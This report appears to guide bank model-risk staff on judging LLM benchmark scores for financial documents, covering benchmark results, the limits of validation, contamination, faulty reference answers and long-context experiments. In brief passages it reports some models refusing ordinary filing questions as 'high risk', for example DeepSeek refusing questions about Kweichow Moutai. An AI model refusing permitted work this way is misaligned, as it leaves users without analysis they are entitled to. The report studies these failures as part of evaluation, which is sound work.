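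The model receives only the parts of the 10-K that the experts judged relevant, usually with a short header naming the company and the filing. Across SECQUE this text averages about 5,400 tokens, a small fraction of a whole 10-K. The question therefore tests whether a model can read a table, choose the right formula and divide, but not whether it can find the table in the full filing.

The judge, GPT-4o, then compares the model's answer with the reference and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. Because the judge's score can vary between runs, Ben Yoash and colleagues run it five times and add up the points. A total of 6 or more counts as correct, 4 or 5 as partly correct, and anything lower as wrong. If a model gets the 2024 ratio right but picks the wrong interest figure for 2023, its answer still counts as fully correct if four runs give it 1 point and the fifth gives it 2, for a total of 6.

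Ben Yoash and colleagues chose these seemingly lenient thresholds to match the verdicts of financial experts on 124 answers. When the judge rated an answer fully correct, the experts agreed about 90% of the time. It gave that rating to only 80% of the answers that the experts considered fully correct, and its three-way grade matched theirs in 75% of cases. The answers were picked because several automated judges had disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary answers is probably higher.

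The last step is to turn grades into a percentage, and the result depends on how partly correct answers count. GPT-4o, the best of seven models in 2025, scored 69% if only fully correct answers count and 79% if partly correct ones earn half a point. A vendor could truthfully quote either number. The question itself also leaves a choice of convention, since an analyst who includes interest income in operating earnings would calculate a different ratio from the same page than one who excludes it.

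### FinanceBench and DocFinQA

Two older benchmarks still appear in vendors' material. FinanceBench (2023) was an early attempt to ask questions about entire filings. GPT-4, the best model at the time, answered only 19% correctly when software had to search for the relevant passages first. DocFinQA (2024) reused 7,437 arithmetic questions that others had written about short excerpts and asked them about the whole filing, which proved much harder.

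Both sets have been public for years, so a high score today may partly reflect answers a model saw in training. Newer tests of the same kind measure progress better. GPT-5 and o3 each scored 81% on a Snorkel AI set of 10-K questions that models have to answer using database queries and other tools. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since.

### Results in 2026

The table below adds three benchmarks with harder or longer tasks. *CorpFin* (Vals AI, 2026) has 858 expert-written questions on 43 credit agreements. *Finance Agent v2* (Vals AI, 2026) covers the work of a junior investment-banking analyst. *AnalystBench* (Pham, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 20 report-writing tasks.

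| Benchmark | What the model works from | Highest scores | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Touchstone | Five passages that search software selects | 88.4%, Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out failed searches | *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, August 2026 |
| LEDGER | The whole report | 91.4% for one figure at a time and 77.2% for all figures at once, Qwen3.6-27B | Moslonka and colleagues, June 2026 |
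| Fin-RATE | The right passages | One passage: 57.5%, Fin-R1. Across companies: 43.6%, GPT-5. Across years: 43.5%, GPT-5 | Jiang and colleagues, February 2026 |
| KG-MuLQA | The whole agreement, in parts if very long | Easy questions: F1 of 0.67, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Hard questions: 0.37, Llama 3.1 405B | Tatarinov and colleagues, January 2026 |
| CorpFin | Selected pages, or as much of the agreement as fits | 73.2%, Claude Opus 5 | Vals AI, 12 August 2026 |
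| Finance Agent v2 | Filings that the model finds itself | 57.9%, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Vals AI, 9 June 2026 |
| AnalystBench | Document collections of up to millions of tokens | Over 90% on executive summaries and 25–40% on long syntheses, GPT-5.1 | Pham and colleagues, July 2026 |

All these scores predate the strongest models of December 2026, which would probably do better on most of the tasks.

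On Financial Touchstone, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, answered about 74% of all questions correctly, compared with 82.8% for human annotators. Its higher score of 88.4% leaves out 575 questions for which the search software supplied too little text, and it got only about one in eight of those right. That score is not comparable with the human figure, because the annotators had to find everything in the report themselves. The 74% is more relevant to a bank, which uses the whole system, though a better search component would raise it. Working analysts may also do worse than the annotators, who had no deadline.

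The same benchmark shows how much a score can depend on the grading rules. In December 2025, the University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025) put Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place with 91.6%. In the 2026 update, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.6% and came thirteenth. Between the two, the benchmark's developer rewrote the six questions, tightened the judge's instructions and added 89 questions. The model's measured hallucination rate fell from 3.2% to 0.08%, probably in part because the new rules class a misread table as an ordinary error rather than a hallucination.

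Fin-RATE has 2,500 questions of each of three types: those about a single passage, those that compare companies, and those that follow one company over several years. The 17 models tested averaged about 29% accuracy on single passages, 10% across companies and 14% across years. Fin-R1, a model trained specially for finance, had the highest score on single passages, 57.5%, but scored only 3.3% on company comparisons, so a bank that needed a model to compare companies could not have relied on its single-passage score.

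Human experts scored between 83% and 92% on the three tasks, so the questions are answerable. A partly correct answer earns no credit. On single passages, GPT-5 gave 1,074 fully correct answers, 1,036 that were sound but left out something important, and 384 with factual errors, compared with 18 with factual errors from the experts. GPT-5 was also one of the three judges, which is a reason for some caution about its lead.

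LEDGER is the closest of these tests to bulk extraction, but Moslonka and colleagues tested four small models, and those results are weak evidence of how the best current models would perform. They show that a model that does well in one format may not do well in another. Ministral, the second-best model when asked for one figure at a time, found 87.9% of the figures that way but only 41.4% when it had to return all of them together.

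#### Credit agreements

Tatarinov and colleagues score each question's difficulty by adding the number of links a model must follow, the number of comparisons it must make between sets of people or roles, and one point if there can be several answers. A level 1 question might ask for a person's job title. A level 5 question might ask for everyone who holds one position but not another at the company with a given address. The share of "not found" responses rose from 15% at level 1 to 77% at level 5, even though the answers were in the agreements. The models are now old, and each had to answer up to 50 questions at once, which may have made the task harder than normal use.

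The questions in CorpFin are much closer to what a lender would ask. For one question, the model must find the leverage limit above which the borrower can no longer freely pay dividends and make investments (3.25 to 1.00). Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark because scores have "saturated", although the best model still gets more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

Scores have also risen slowly across one developer's models. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, scored 63.1%, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.4%. Either the remaining questions are hard in ways that general model improvements don't address, or some of the reference answers are open to dispute. Disputable answers probably explain some of the slow progress, because the set includes questions of opinion, such as whether a definition of EBITDA is unusual.

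#### Analysts' tasks and reports

In Finance Agent v2, a model has two hours and six tools, including a search of SEC filings and a calculator. Its answer is scored against a list of weighted checks, and failing a check marked as a "dealbreaker" reduces the score for that question to zero. In June, Claude Fable 5 came second with 56.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 third with 53.9%. No model passed every check on more than 46% of the questions that month. By 30 August the highest score had reached 60.6%, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a vendor's guide for buyers.

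The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 led with 48.3% when Vals AI released the first version of the benchmark in 2025. The rise in top scores since then understates progress because the second version has harder questions and tighter tolerances.

The overall score also obscures large differences between tasks. The leading models exceeded 70% on earnings analysis and on general questions about a company's figures or business, but none exceeded 23% on building a financial model or working out the prices paid in past takeovers.

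Written reports have further problems that a score for correct facts would miss. Expert reviewers told Pham and colleagues that the reports were grounded and kept facts separate from interpretation, but were often imprecise with numbers, unclear, or of little use for making decisions. Letting the model work in steps as an agent raised GPT-5.1's score by 20 percentage points but lowered DeepSeek-R1's by 3. On Deep FinResearch Bench, another test of complete financial reports, AllMind gives professional analysts a quality score of 2.84 on a four-point scale and AI systems 2.31.

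### Where the errors arise

The twenty models made 20,682 errors on Financial Touchstone, and 48.9% of these came from failure to find the right passage. Their average accuracy was 77.9% when the search software supplied enough text and 12.0% when it did not. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar drop on samples of 500 questions. When software chose the passages, GPT-5 scored at most 26.2% on single-passage questions and 10.8% on company comparisons. For comparisons, the search often missed one of the companies altogether.

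A newer model can do little about this if it receives only the wrong five passages. Changing the search method had mixed results in St. Gallen's follow-up study, where an index that mapped the facts in each report and the links between them raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but raised hallucinations by 6.1. Models that run their own searches may do better. Vals AI found that the top performers tended to use their tools more, though the extra searching may not have caused their higher scores.

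Strong models still make mistakes with tables, periods and units. Tata Consultancy Services reports its revenue in crores, an Indian unit of ten million. Twelve of the twenty models gave its 2022 revenue correctly, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did not. Only two models found Bajaj Finance's revenue growth for 2023, and six invented a figure. In one Fin-RATE example, a model gave two correct revenue shares, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year.

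Simple arithmetic seems to matter less than it used to, mainly because models can now call a calculator. Most of the leading models in Finance Agent v2 use the calculator more than any other tool. Long calculations are still difficult because one wrong input affects every later step. When asked to value a company from its projected cash flows, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano needed 34 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 needed 12. GPT-5.4 Nano's figures were close to the reference but outside the permitted tolerance.

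Newer models have improved most clearly at combining documents. In Fin-RATE, GPT-4.1 with web search scored 37.6% on single passages and 27.3% on company comparisons, while GPT-5 with web search scored about 43% on both. DeepSeek-V3 gave 1,517 empty or irrelevant answers to the 2,500 comparison questions, and its successor V3.2 gave 200. The remaining mistakes can be serious. One model credited the water company Cadiz with another company's improved liquidity, when Cadiz's cash position had worsened. On questions about several years, models often summarised each year without describing the trend.

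Newer models do not always invent fewer figures. On Financial Touchstone, Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 0.08% of answers and the newer Gemini 3 Pro in 1.7%. Mistral 3 hallucinated in 13.0% of answers, although it ranked fifth for accuracy.

Some answers recorded as errors are defensible but differ from the reference answer. Only two of twenty models were marked correct when asked to name Unilever's business segments in 2021. The reference listed five areas in which Unilever planned to grow, such as skin care and plant-based foods, but most models gave the three divisions for which it reported results, which an accountant would probably consider the better answer.

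A published example from Finance Agent v2 raises the same doubt. The question was whether the health insurer Centene owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and the reference answer was no for both years. The model replied that Centene owed nothing when treated as one company but owed rebates in individual states, and it cited a payment of $87.5 million in Missouri. This answer scored 60 out of 100. Insurers calculate these rebates state by state, so the model's answer was arguably better than the reference answer.

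### What the scores leave out

A large gap between two models on the same benchmark usually reflects a real difference, particularly where both received the same passages, as in Financial Touchstone. A small gap is weak evidence of a difference, and scores from different benchmarks cannot be compared. The error breakdowns may be more useful to a bank than the rankings because the bank can use them to design its own tests, which might include unfamiliar units, tables with several years side by side, and questions whose answer is spread over two documents.

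A model's name may not fully identify what the benchmark's developer tested. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 Financial Touchstone questions as "high risk" when the developer used the vendor's service, but answered all 20 through a reseller. The apparent triggers included a quoted speech by Xi Jinping in the annual report of the distiller Kweichow Moutai and a mention of the Hong Kong protests in Ralph Lauren's 10-K. The developer also could not confirm which version of DeepSeek produced the answers for two entries, because both runs used the same undated label.

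Nearly all the documents in these benchmarks are public filings by listed companies. Many of a bank's borrowers are private firms that send in scanned accounts, and the scores don't measure how well a model handles those. Every report in Financial Touchstone is in English, and the benchmark has six question types, whereas earlier research found 169 in analysts' reports.

Most of the questions can also be answered from the text, so the scores reveal little about whether a model declines to answer when it should. FailSafeQA is an exception because it withholds or damages the document. Vals AI runs each model three times on Finance Agent v2 and reports the average, which makes the score steadier but doesn't show how often the model's answers changed between runs. None of these benchmarks removes a fact from a document to test whether the model's conclusion changes.

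Calder's bank could learn something from several of these tests, but they don't show whether a tool can check Calder's compliance with its covenant. LEDGER's 31 figures include debt but not EBITDA, which Moslonka and colleagues left out because its definition varies. CorpFin has questions about leverage limits like Calder's. None of KG-MuLQA's 20,139 questions on credit agreements is about a covenant. A model could do well on all three without taking the definition of EBITDA from a credit agreement, applying it to the borrower's accounts and comparing the result with the limit.

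## How model-risk practice treats benchmark claims

Vendors quote benchmark scores when they sell to banks, and a model-risk team must decide what those scores prove. AI developers and model-risk staff can misunderstand each other from the start because they mean different things by "benchmarking."

### Two meanings of benchmarking

AI developers benchmark a model by scoring it on a public test set, whereas in model-risk management, as in SR 26-2, benchmarking means comparing the model with another model. The 2011 guidance, reproduced in full in FDIC (2024), defines it as comparing a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from alternative data or models. For example, a bank might check its credit model against a vendor's, or a fast pricing model against a more accurate one that takes too long to run every day. SR 15-18, a Federal Reserve letter quoted in slides by U.S. Bank, calls the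 second model a "benchmark or challenger" model. Banks also compare their models with those of other banks. *Capital Models Benchmarking*, from the derivatives trade body ISDA, describes a like-for-like comparison of firms' internal models on hypothetical portfolios.

This kind of comparison has no reference answers. Suppose Calder's bank runs a second language model on the same 10-K, and the second model reports debt of $310 million where the bank's tool reported $290 million. One of them may have misread a table or counted leases as debt. Under the 2011 text, banks should investigate such differences without assuming that their own model is at fault. If the two models agree, that is evidence in the tool's favour, but the text warns of a "false degree of comfort". This warning is relevant to language models because two of them can easily misread the same table in the same way.

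The two kinds of benchmarking support different parts of a validation:

| Part of validation | Running a second model on the bank's files | A score on a public benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Useful, and the 2026 guidance lists it here | Some use, as one piece of developmental testing |
| Outcomes analysis | Not a substitute, because the second model can also be wrong | Not a substitute, because the answers come from other documents and another use |
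| Ongoing monitoring | Useful, and the 2011 guidance listed it here | Limited use, since repeating the test can reveal that a vendor has changed the model |

The closest thing to a public benchmark score in the 2011 text is a result on a holdout sample, data that developers set aside while building a model. The text calls such results an important part of development but no substitute for back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with what later happened. A public score is usually weaker evidence than a holdout result because the bank did not choose the questions and cannot be sure that the developer kept them out of training.

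### The argument that a score is not validation

Payzun and colleagues argue that benchmark results should be "an input to validation, not validation itself". They work for Prometeia, an Italian firm that validates such systems for financial institutions, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Their position paper reports no experiment, but readers can test its main premises against other studies.

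A bank deploys a whole chain of components, while most benchmarks test a model or a task in isolation. Financial Touchstone shows how much the rest of the chain can matter. Its search software failed on 19% of the questions. On the rest, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.6%. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* suggests that a mid-ranked model with a strong search component might beat the best model with a weak one. A rough calculation supports this, assuming both models answer 12% of questions correctly when the search fails, which was the average across all models. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a 5% search failure rate would then roughly match Claude Opus 4.6 with a 19% failure rate, and both systems would answer 73% to 74% of all questions correctly.

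Evidence is more mixed for the premise that an institution's own documents differ from those in a benchmark. All twenty models did slightly better on American reports than on others, and Indian reports produced the most hallucinations, so a bank in Mumbai should not expect its results to match the published percentage. However, the models ranked in broadly the same order on American and other reports, so their ranking may carry over to new documents better than their scores do. A scanned loan amendment, though, differs more from the benchmark documents than a foreign annual report does.

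Payzun and colleagues also warn that averages can hide rare but severe failures. Eight models from Chinese developers refused to answer in 18 of 23,736 attempts on Financial Touchstone, or 0.08%. Fifteen of the refusals came from three DeepSeek models, which each refused the same five questions about the distiller Kweichow Moutai. A bank that lends to Chinese state-owned companies could encounter refusals far more often than the average.

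A model's average score can also hide differences between tasks. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) scored four models from 0 to 5 on five investment-banking tasks. The open model Llama 3.3 70B trailed the three commercial models by about one point overall. According to the main judge, the gap was 0.84 points on the simplest extraction task and 2.23 points on finding comparable past deals. A bank that looked only at the average might reject the model for work it does fairly well or accept it for work it does badly. These figures are too uncertain to use as more than an illustration, because the study had only one or two tasks of each kind.

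Another premise is that benchmarks do not test sequences of actions. Suppose an agent is required to check Calder's credit agreement for amendments before quoting the covenant limit. It skips the check, but the agreement has no amendments, so its answer of 3.0 is correct and receives full marks on a test of the final answer. When the agent skips the check for the next borrower, it misses an amendment that lowers the limit to 2.75 and quotes the wrong figure. Ahuja, an investment banker, describes skipped steps as a common failure that question-and-answer tests cannot detect.

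This premise is becoming less true, because newer benchmarks include multi-step work. *SQBench* (2026), for example, has 220 workflow tasks from finance and three other sectors. But it runs each task only once per system, so its scores don't measure whether an agent that succeeds at a task once would succeed again. It also reports neither a human baseline nor how well its LLM judge agrees with other graders.

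The last premise is that replacing a model can invalidate earlier results. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, found that newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat their predecessors on routine office tasks such as querying a database. Roig works for Kamiwaza, an AI vendor that promotes the benchmark, and the models are now old. The finding still gives a bank reason not to assume that an upgrade improves every task. After an update, the earlier results may still hold, but the bank needs to repeat its tests to confirm that.

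Together, these premises make a strong case against approving a system on the basis of its underlying model's high public score, but a much weaker case against fixed test sets in general. A bank could answer all five objections while still using a fixed set of questions with reference answers, if it ran the whole system on its own files, reported serious errors separately, inspected the intermediate steps and repeated the test after every change. Payzun and colleagues want institutions to build such sets. They also want the amount of evidence to depend on the use, so a low-risk internal assistant would need less than a system that helps assess creditworthiness.

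### When the score itself is unreliable

Benchmark scores are often inaccurate even for what they cover. The causes include leaked questions, faulty reference answers, small samples and tests that do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure.

#### Leaked questions

A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can score well from memory, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common causes. Developers may collect the benchmark's files when gathering training data from the web, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. They may also fine-tune a model on question sets that resemble the benchmark, or deliberately add its questions to raise the score. Software that removes exact copies from the training data can miss paraphrases.

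*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence that test questions leak into training data. It tested four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one question from a public test set, and could keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of one set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in the original.

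ERNIE had the highest average of the four models over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2. When the study counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. This correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those questions even if it had never seen them. Two of the other models lost less than 1.5 points, so a high score is not in itself a sign of contamination.

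The study also found traces of leakage in finished models. One task required a four-part harmony but did not specify each voice's range. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four vocal ranges that the hidden grading test checks.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much leaked questions can raise a model's benchmark scores. A small model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for one trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. Three full copies is a large amount, so accidental leakage would probably have a smaller effect.

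None of these experiments used financial benchmarks. Financial Touchstone kept its questions offline until publication and then looked for signs of leakage. If models had memorised the answers, they should have done about as well when the search failed, but their accuracy collapsed. Leakage should also have favoured older reports, which have been online longer, yet accuracy was 76.8% on reports from 2021 and 81.0% on those from 2023. Both results are reassuring about the models tested so far, but the data are now public, so future models may train on them.

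#### Faulty reference answers

*FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) rechecked four public sets of financial calculation questions and changed between 9.7% and 30% of the questions in each set because the reference answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous. On the largest set, CodeFinQA, DeepSeek-V3 originally beat DeepSeek-R1 by seven questions out of 795. After the revision, R1 led by 16. Tang and colleagues also changed the grading criteria, so the corrected answers explain only part of the change. Both models' scores rose by more than 23 percentage points, although only 14% of the questions had changed.

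Wrong reference answers also limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. Tang and colleagues corrected 55 of the 795 answers in CodeFinQA, or 6.9%. A model that answered every question correctly would score only about 93% against the original answers. If a vendor reported 95% against those answers, a validator should ask why the vendor's model matched some of the wrong ones.

The proportion of faulty questions in a benchmark matters more as models improve. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 errors on a financial calculation benchmark and traced seven to the question or the reference answer. A few faulty questions hardly affect the result of a model that makes many real mistakes, but they can account for much of the remaining error rate once real mistakes are rare. A comparison between two models that make few real mistakes may therefore mostly reflect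 faults in the benchmark.

Careful checking can remove many of these problems before publication, but it takes a lot of work. *FinMMDocR* (2025), a benchmark on financial documents, discarded 159 of its 759 draft questions and revised 494 of the remaining 600. Most revisions corrected the record of where in the document a figure came from.

#### Small samples and mismatched tests

One of the four sets that Tang and colleagues rechecked has only 47 questions. On the original version, DeepSeek-V3 scored 80.9% and DeepSeek-R1 83.0%, a difference of one question. A statistical test would show that this gap is too small to rely on. However, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

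That review was mainly about construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of it, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers. A test of "covenant analysis" would have a similar weakness if every question quoted the covenant and all the figures in one paragraph, because much of an analyst's work is finding the covenant and the figures and matching them.

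The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, not only financial ones. Its percentages are approximate because the categories involve judgment, and agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was moderate (a kappa of 0.524).

### The case for public benchmarks

Despite these faults, a bank that ignored public benchmarks would have trouble deciding which models to test. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026) of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia gives five reasons why testing every candidate in-house is hard to sustain. New models appear too quickly, and running hundreds of combinations of models and tasks is expensive. Each vendor must pass security and supplier checks before the bank can send it any internal data. Good test questions are hard to write, and they go out of date as products and regulations change.

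Hudson's alternative combines 452 public benchmarks into scores for 38 areas of banking and covers 288 models. Each benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how well it still separates the best recent models, what share of recent models have a score on it, and how new those models are. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054, even though it separates the best models well. Hudson acknowledges that a specialised compliance test can get a low weight because few developers report results on it.

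Hudson also expects the weighting to suppress contaminated benchmarks, because they stop separating the best models once those models all score highly. That works if the questions have leaked to every developer. If they have leaked to only one, that developer's model can pull ahead of the rest, and the benchmark's weight may rise. Hudson recommends the method for preliminary screening and does not present it as a replacement for internal evaluation.

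In-house tests also have weaknesses. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) describes tests that the software company Atlassian built from its own material. Most of the tasks have between 500 and about 1,000 items. A language model supplied most of the labels, which can therefore contain the same mistakes the test is meant to find. If a bank builds a test in a hurry, its answers could be less reliable than those in a public benchmark that outsiders have spent years correcting.

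#### Do public scores predict other work?

The strongest evidence that scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analysed 96 model configurations with scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks with many steps, and one of those four concerns banking. Zhu predicted the scores on each of the four from the models' average on the other eleven benchmarks, and the predictions explained 77% of the variation between models.

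Part of this success is because newer models tend to be better at everything. Release date and scale alone explained 46% of the variation, but they are little help to a bank choosing between two large models from the same month. The typical prediction error was nearly half a standard deviation, which is small compared with the gap between the best and worst of 96 configurations but may exceed the gap between the top few.

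Other studies are less encouraging. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that commonsense tests predicted performance on related language tasks unevenly, and that reworked versions were not much better. Roig compared 35 model configurations and concluded that traditional rankings predicted performance on office tasks poorly. These results may differ from Zhu's partly because of the choice of models and tasks. Roig tested mostly older open models on narrow, repetitive work, whereas Zhu predicted one prominent benchmark from others on the same leaderboard.

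None of the three studies compared public scores with results on an institution's own documents, the comparison a bank most needs. On present evidence, a bank can reasonably use public scores to draw up a shortlist, but they are a poor basis for choosing among the models on it. A bank that tests several shortlisted models on its own documents can check whether the public ranking matches the ranking there.

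### A vendor's claim of 95%

In an invented example, a vendor offers Calder's bank a product with "95% accuracy on financial documents". A validator could sensibly start with questions the vendor can answer from its records, because the answers may change the figure before anyone spends money on a trial.

1. **What counts as one correct answer?** The vendor counts a question as correct if the number is right and does not check the cited page. Definitions vary even among financial benchmarks, as *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) shows. FinQA requires only the right number, while FinRank also requires at least one correct supporting passage. If the product gives Calder's debt as $290 million but cites a page about pensions, it passes by FinQA's rule and fails by FinRank's.

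2. **Which cases did you leave out?** The test had 1,200 questions, but the vendor excluded 120 for which its search component found nothing useful. The product answered 1,026 of the other 1,080 correctly, which is where the 95% comes from. The bank would experience a failed search as a failure of the product, so the relevant score is 1,026 out of 1,200, or 85.5%.

3. **How many documents did you use?** The questions came from 40 annual reports, with 30 questions on each. If errors within a report have a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,200 answers carry about as much information as 308 independent ones. The 95% interval around 85.5% then runs from about 82% to 89%, so the advertised figure lies well outside it.

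4. **Who checked the reference answers?** The validator should ask for an independent check of a random sample, including answers the vendor marked as correct, because the product and the reference answer can share a mistake.

5. **Could the model have seen the answers in training?** The reports were on the web for years before the test. The vendor could repeat it on reports published after the model's training ended, or alter some figures in the old ones. If Calder's 10-K now gives its debt as $340 million throughout and the product still answers $290 million, the product is not relying on the document.

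6. **Is the tested system the one we would get?** The validator needs the model version, the search settings, the standing instructions and the access route. If the vendor has since moved to a cheaper model, the test describes a product that is no longer for sale.

7. **What were the wrong answers?** A list sorted by type and severity would show whether they were mostly rounding differences or figures from the wrong year. It would also show what the test never covered. All 40 documents were annual reports, so the score provides no evidence about covenants in credit agreements or about the quality of a lending recommendation.

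8. **How does the product perform on our files?** The vendor cannot answer this alone. The bank has to choose the files, prepare the reference answers and decide in advance which errors would rule the product out. The earlier answers might justify a trial on extracting figures from annual reports, but they give the bank no reason to rely on the product's recommendation about Calder's loan.

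## Experiments that change only the length, the wording or the run

A benchmark score averages over questions that differ in many ways, so it seldom shows why a model got a particular one wrong. A controlled experiment is better suited to finding the cause, because the researcher keeps the question and the relevant facts the same, changes one feature of the input, and attributes any change in the answers to that feature.

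Suppose Calder's bank asks a model which legal settlements fall due next year. The bank first gives the model only the two-page note on litigation, then the complete 10-K. Both include the $12 million settlement. If the model finds it in the note but misses it in the 10-K, the extra text is the likely cause, because the question and the model's financial knowledge are the same in both tests.

Changing only the length is hard, however, because extra pages add content and move the settlement further from the start of the input or from the question. Researchers disagree about long documents largely because they have separated these effects in different ways.

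### Position and length in the early experiments

The best-known result, on the effect of position, comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a set of short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others covered related subjects. The researchers varied where in the set the passage with the answer appeared.

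| Position of the answer among 20 passages | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| Fifth | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| Tenth | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| Fifteenth | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| Last | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| No passages at all | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| Only the useful passage | 88.3% | 76.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower when the answer was in the tenth of 20 passages than when it had no passages and had to rely on memory. The 20 passages came to only about 3,000 tokens. A version with a context window four times as large scored almost the same as the original at every position, so the larger window let the model accept more text but did not help it use the text. Claude 1.3's accuracy barely changed with position, so even in 2023 some models had little trouble finding answers in the middle.

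Gupta, Sharma and Zhao (2024), three researchers at JPMorgan, applied the method to finance in *Systematic Evaluation of Long-Context LLMs on Financial Concepts*. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo sets of financial news headlines and asked for every item about a given company. The shortest inputs had 116 headlines (4,000 tokens) and the longest had 4,010 (128,000 tokens). In each input, between one and ten headlines were correct answers. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.99 on the shortest inputs to 0.40 on the longest. When the request added a second condition, such as a date range or a negative tone, scores fell almost to zero beyond 32,000 tokens.

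At 128,000 tokens, among the longest inputs, 42% of GPT-4 Turbo's responses to requests about a company and a tone were degenerate, for example repeating one article number over and over. Both models did better when the instruction came before the headlines than after them. Neither was consistently weaker on material in the middle of the input.

Gupta and colleagues kept near misses, such as headlines about similarly named companies, at 10% to 20% of the text, so an input 32 times as long contained roughly 32 times as many of them. It is therefore unclear whether the added length or the additional near misses lowered the scores.

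Position still affects accuracy in some recent models. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options instead of generating free text, on inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three were least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle. GPT-4o showed no such pattern on headlines, so a bank that wants to know whether the position of Calder's settlement lowers accuracy has to test its own model with the note in different places.

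### Length when the model has found the evidence

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether these failures occur only because a long text hides the relevant passage. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and put filler between the facts and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word.

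With essays as filler, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the same problems was 24.2% lower than without filler. Most of this drop appeared within the first 7,000 of the 128,000 tokens the model accepts.

Du and colleagues then removed possible distractions one at a time. They replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. In one example, a model received x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces. Its output copied every condition correctly and gave x2 as 100, but then stated that x3 could not be determined. Accuracy also fell when they moved the facts next to the question. With 30,000 spaces in front, losses reached 20% for Llama and 17% for a Mistral model.

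The strictest version of the experiment used masking, a software change that stops the model from attending to the filler. The model could use only the facts and the question, as in the short version, but these were still as far apart as when the filler was visible. Llama's accuracy on the multiple-choice problems still fell by 21.1 points, from 62.8% to 41.7%.

The larger commercial models of the time were much steadier. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on the multiple-choice problems and 7.0 on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 improved on the mathematics. The Claude results are hard to interpret because the paper prints identical figures for two different tasks. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on the commercial models, so the finding that length hurts performance despite perfect recall applies only to two small open models.

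A related experiment supports this for somewhat larger models. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) supplied the same evidence either as a compact extract or inside the full text. On its scale, 1 means the model benefits from the evidence as much as it would from a hand-picked extract. Qwen3-14B fell from 0.980 to 0.150 as the full text grew longer, but stayed near 1 at every length when it received the extract. Gemma3-12B reached only about 0.84 even with the extract, so shortening the input did not solve all its problems.

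These results suggest a remedy in which the model copies out the relevant text and then answers from the copy alone. When Du and colleagues tried this on school mathematics with about 26,000 tokens of filler, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The remedy depends on copying the right text, which is easy when the question is about one fact but much harder when a credit officer asks whether to renew a loan and nobody has listed the passages that matter.

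### Attention and competing text

Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. Before producing each token, the model scores every earlier token for apparent relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The relevant sentence's share is E / (E + R), where E is e raised to that sentence's score and R is the sum of the same quantity over all the other text. Actual models do this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

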